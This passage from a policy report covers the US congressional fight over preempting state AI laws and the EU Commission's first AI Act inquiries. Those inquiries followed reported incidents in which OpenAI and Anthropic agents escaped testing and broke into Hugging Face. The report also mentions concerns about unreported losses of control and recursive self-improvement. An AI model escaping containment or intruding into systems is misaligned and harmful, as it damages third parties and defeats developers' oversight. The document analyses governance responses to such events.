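Trump has reason to veto Trahan's revision. In March his administration asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and a federal floor would let them continue. Trahan therefore needs Republican support, but by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him. Without a floor, she would face opposition from fellow Democrats. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, said he would reject a federal ceiling and was drafting a testing and audit bill with a floor.

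The same division prevents Republicans from passing a federal limit on state AI laws. The administration can still try to override those laws through federal agencies. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, Broadband Breakfast reported.

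Democrats also have to agree on which committees should write an AI law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, while the Kill Switch Act went to the homeland security committee. The department a bill puts in charge affects which committee handles it, so an argument about whether Commerce or Homeland Security should be able to stop a model is partly an argument between committees.

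A select panel on AI could bring together work now split among committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December he lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position. A new panel would give AI more attention, but the existing committees might be slow to take up its proposals.

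House members from both parties had meanwhile formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Moran and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer. More than two dozen members joined in November. They plan to help write bills and to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to learn what happened when an AI incident occurs. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the full House, but it may help find the Republican votes that Trahan needs.

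Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected Congress to act but doubted that the result would be comprehensive. Some states will probably act sooner. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's state senate, plans to bring back HB 286. The White House told Utah's senators in February that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

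## Brussels since August 2026: the first use of the AI Act's powers over frontier models

The European Commission already had the power to stop a dangerous model in Europe while Congress was debating who should have it in the United States. On 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. The developers' duties had applied for a year, but until then the Commission could only ask them to comply.

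### From a question to a fine

The Commission normally begins with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a developer must hand over the documents that officials need to check whether it meets its duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules, in force since 10 August. They cover the technical means a company must use to give access to its model, and the company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings in writing.

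The Commission can then order a company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, pointed out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Three per cent of a year's sales is

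0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days of revenue.

A company in a close race might accept that to release a model a month early. Losing its European customers would hurt it more. But an order to take a model off the market doesn't affect a model the company is still testing internally, so none of these powers would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can vote by simple majority to alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and the Commission can respond with requests, evaluations and orders, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The Commission's list of members includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the code of practice, and Charlotte Stix, who led the study of loss-of-control definitions. The chairman, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge University's Centre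 for the Study of Existential Risk. Few people are better placed to judge a loss of control than those who have studied it, and most of the 60 are academics with other specialities, though someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could still object to these choices.

### The requests of August and November

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally.

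In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about security, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq's article puts the copyright group at more than 30. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. The security questions covered how companies protect and contain their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how companies monitor them after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

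The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen later told reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. That overstates the law, because the requirement comes from the voluntary code, not Article 55 of the Act. A recital in the Act treats internal and independent testing as alternatives, so Meta, which did not sign the code, could dispute that it must use outside experts.

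Virkkunen also disclosed in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on Friday 6 November, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, was that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a duty to report incidents cannot be enough by itself, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its first break-in.

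Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or the next. Bloomberg's sources dated the questions about the incidents to October, a month earlier than Virkkunen did. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law.

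### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The AI Act's powers may not cover the escapes, because they happened while the companies were testing the agents, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought legislators had never envisaged agents escaping from a test, and he considered it a stretch to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

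A Commission official answered him anonymously in the same report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

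The comparison is a good reason to have a law on escapes, but a weaker reason to think that this law covers them. In EU product law, a company places something on the market by supplying it to others in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply its agents to Hugging Face. Scannell has the better argument on the text of the exemption.

The Commission has a stronger case if it focuses on what the companies did before the escape. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Other parts of the Act also impose duties early. A developer must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends. Virkkunen relied on this broader reading in October,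 when she said in an interview that the Act "covers the whole life cycle" of the most capable models (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026).

Defence lawyers would answer that the duty in Article 55 falls on a "provider", meaning a company that places a model on the market. If OpenAI released one of the models in question in Europe, the Commission could argue that the company should have assessed the risks of developing it, but this argument is much harder to make for a model that was never released.

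The Commission's question about which models were involved therefore matters, because a company that tests a model it already sells in Europe can no longer say that the model has not reached the market. Anthropic's case is further complicated because its testing partner, Irregular, mistakenly gave Claude real internet access in a test that was supposed to be simulated. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and this test was not planned as one.

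The dates could help the companies too, because these break-ins all happened before the Commission could fine anybody. Either company could argue that a fine for the break-ins would be retroactive, although the duties already applied. According to KultureGeek, the Commission has also asked how the companies changed their risk assessments after the incidents. A fine for doing too little in the autumn would not be retroactive.

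Internal use raises a similar difficulty without any escape. A recital in the Act says that its duties on models should not apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory might argue that using an unreleased model to design its successor qualifies. Safety advocates worry about this use because it could lead to recursive self-improvement. California's SB 53, which the Trump administration wants Congress to override, is clearer on this point because it covers internal use directly.

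The companies that signed the code promised to contain and assess models during development, so the Commission can cite that promise against them. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the Commission imposes a fine and a company challenges it, the EU's courts will decide how far the exemption goes, which could take years.

### An office with 40 safety staff

Virkkunen said in the summer that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The *New York Times* also gave the safety unit about 40 people in September. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter had wanted 100. With about ten companies to question, 40 people come to

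40 ÷ 10 = 4 officials per company,

and some of them have to write guidance and follow new research as well. Virkkunen herself says that models have become so advanced that assessing them takes more expertise and more time.

The Commission added 38 people to the AI Office for enforcement, according to an Associated Press report in Financial Express, *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Even if all 38 had gone to the safety unit, it would have had fewer than 80 people. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the AI Office's work, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to Mythos. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser.

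A small office in Brussels will still depend on people inside the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool that employees can use to report violations. The tool costs little compared with hiring engineers, and an employee may know about an escape that the company has not reported.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on losses of control, people's ability to monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reported that the experts thought many incidents might be going unreported. They also warned that leading laboratories were investing in more powerful models without adequate security, and that more capable models tended to drift further from what their designers intended.

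### Virkkunen, Voss and the call for penalties

Virkkunen says Europe needs no new law for this. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, she told Axios (*5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026) that the Act already covered AI agents because it does not depend on a particular technology. In October she said that Europe was "well equipped". She blames the incidents on competition, arguing that companies no longer spend enough time and money on testing. According to Newmoney, she told reporters in Dublin that keeping control of AI systems is a requirement of the Act. The Act partly supports her on agents, since an agent is a general-purpose model with access to tools. Her position is less convincing on testing, where the Commission has to argue around an explicit exemption.

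The main domestic criticism is that the Commission has been slow and has too few staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described complaints about both, including some from von der Leyen's own political camp. One critic was Axel Voss, who had led Parliament's work on the abandoned AI liability directive.

The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". Researchers and civil society groups had already urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission sent its first requests within four weeks, which is quick for Brussels. Formal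 proceedings in December or January would also fall within Touzet's six months.

The Commission has a diplomatic reason to be cautious. After it fined Google €890 million under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A case against OpenAI might be easier to defend, because Trump's own Federal Trade Commission is investigating the same companies. In Lisbon, Virkkunen pointed out that several American states were investigating too.

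Some members of Parliament want liability rules as well as fines, because fines under the AI Act go to the public budget and a company harmed by an escaped agent receives nothing from them. The EU's revised law on defective products compensates individuals, not businesses such as Hugging Face. National courts can hear a claim, but without the directive the victim may have to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory thousands of kilometres away. The directive's opponents reasonably worried about legal certainty, since developers would have faced new rules on evidence before anyone knew how the AI Act worked.

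### Von der Leyen asks for a slower pace and a faster Europe

On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay and two days after Trump called an AI takeover a hoax, von der Leyen used her State of the Union address to call for pacing the development of frontier models. She cited their disruptive potential and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). In 2023 she had quoted a warning about extinction but asked companies only for voluntary commitments. This time she endorsed a slowdown, which was much easier to do because the heads of the leading American laboratories had already asked for one.

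The AI Act gives her no direct way to bring it about. The Commission can make a developer reduce a risk before selling a model in Europe, but it cannot limit how much computing power a company in San Francisco uses.

At a press conference on 30 November with Jim Hagemann Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI, von der Leyen said European innovation had to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months, not in years". She admitted that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and wanted it to catch up. If Europe relied on foreign AI, she warned, "our progress will be at the mercy of others", Yeni Şafak reported. Snabe proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. Seven planned "gigafactories" would let companies train advanced models in the EU.

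The dependence she worried about had already affected Europeans in June, when the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and European customers could do nothing about it. Virkkunen shares her priority. On the day the Scientific Panel discussed losses of control, Virkkunen said the most important thing was to develop European models faster.

The two speeches can be reconciled, because most of von der Leyen's programme concerns using AI in industry, which does not require more dangerous models. A pause by the leading AI companies would also give European developers time to catch up, so she has an economic interest in a pause, just as Anthropic's critics say the company has an interest in keeping its lead. But European frontier models would add competitors to the race that Virkkunen blames for inadequate testing, though the AI Act would apply to those models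 once they went on sale.

### A monitoring body that Washington rejects

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk's October newsletter, citing Politico, reported that twenty other countries signed the initiative and the EU backed it. The United States opposes international regulation because it expects such rules to slow innovation. Virkkunen replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and promised to keep seeking an agreement, including through the G7.

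The American objection applies better to a body that issues licences than to one that collects information. A monitor could count incidents, compare test results and warn governments without delaying a model. However, it would need companies to share information they might prefer to keep secret, and the American government could worry about that information reaching rivals. The leading developers are American, so without Washington's cooperation a monitor would have to rely mainly on what they chose to publish.

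The EU can partly make up for this, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from any company that sells a frontier model in Europe. But the Commission must treat much of what it receives as confidential, so it could not simply pass it on to a new organisation. By late November, officials in Brussels were hoping for a global deal after the American midterms, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The elections changed control of Congress from January, but Trump still decides which international bodies his administration works with.
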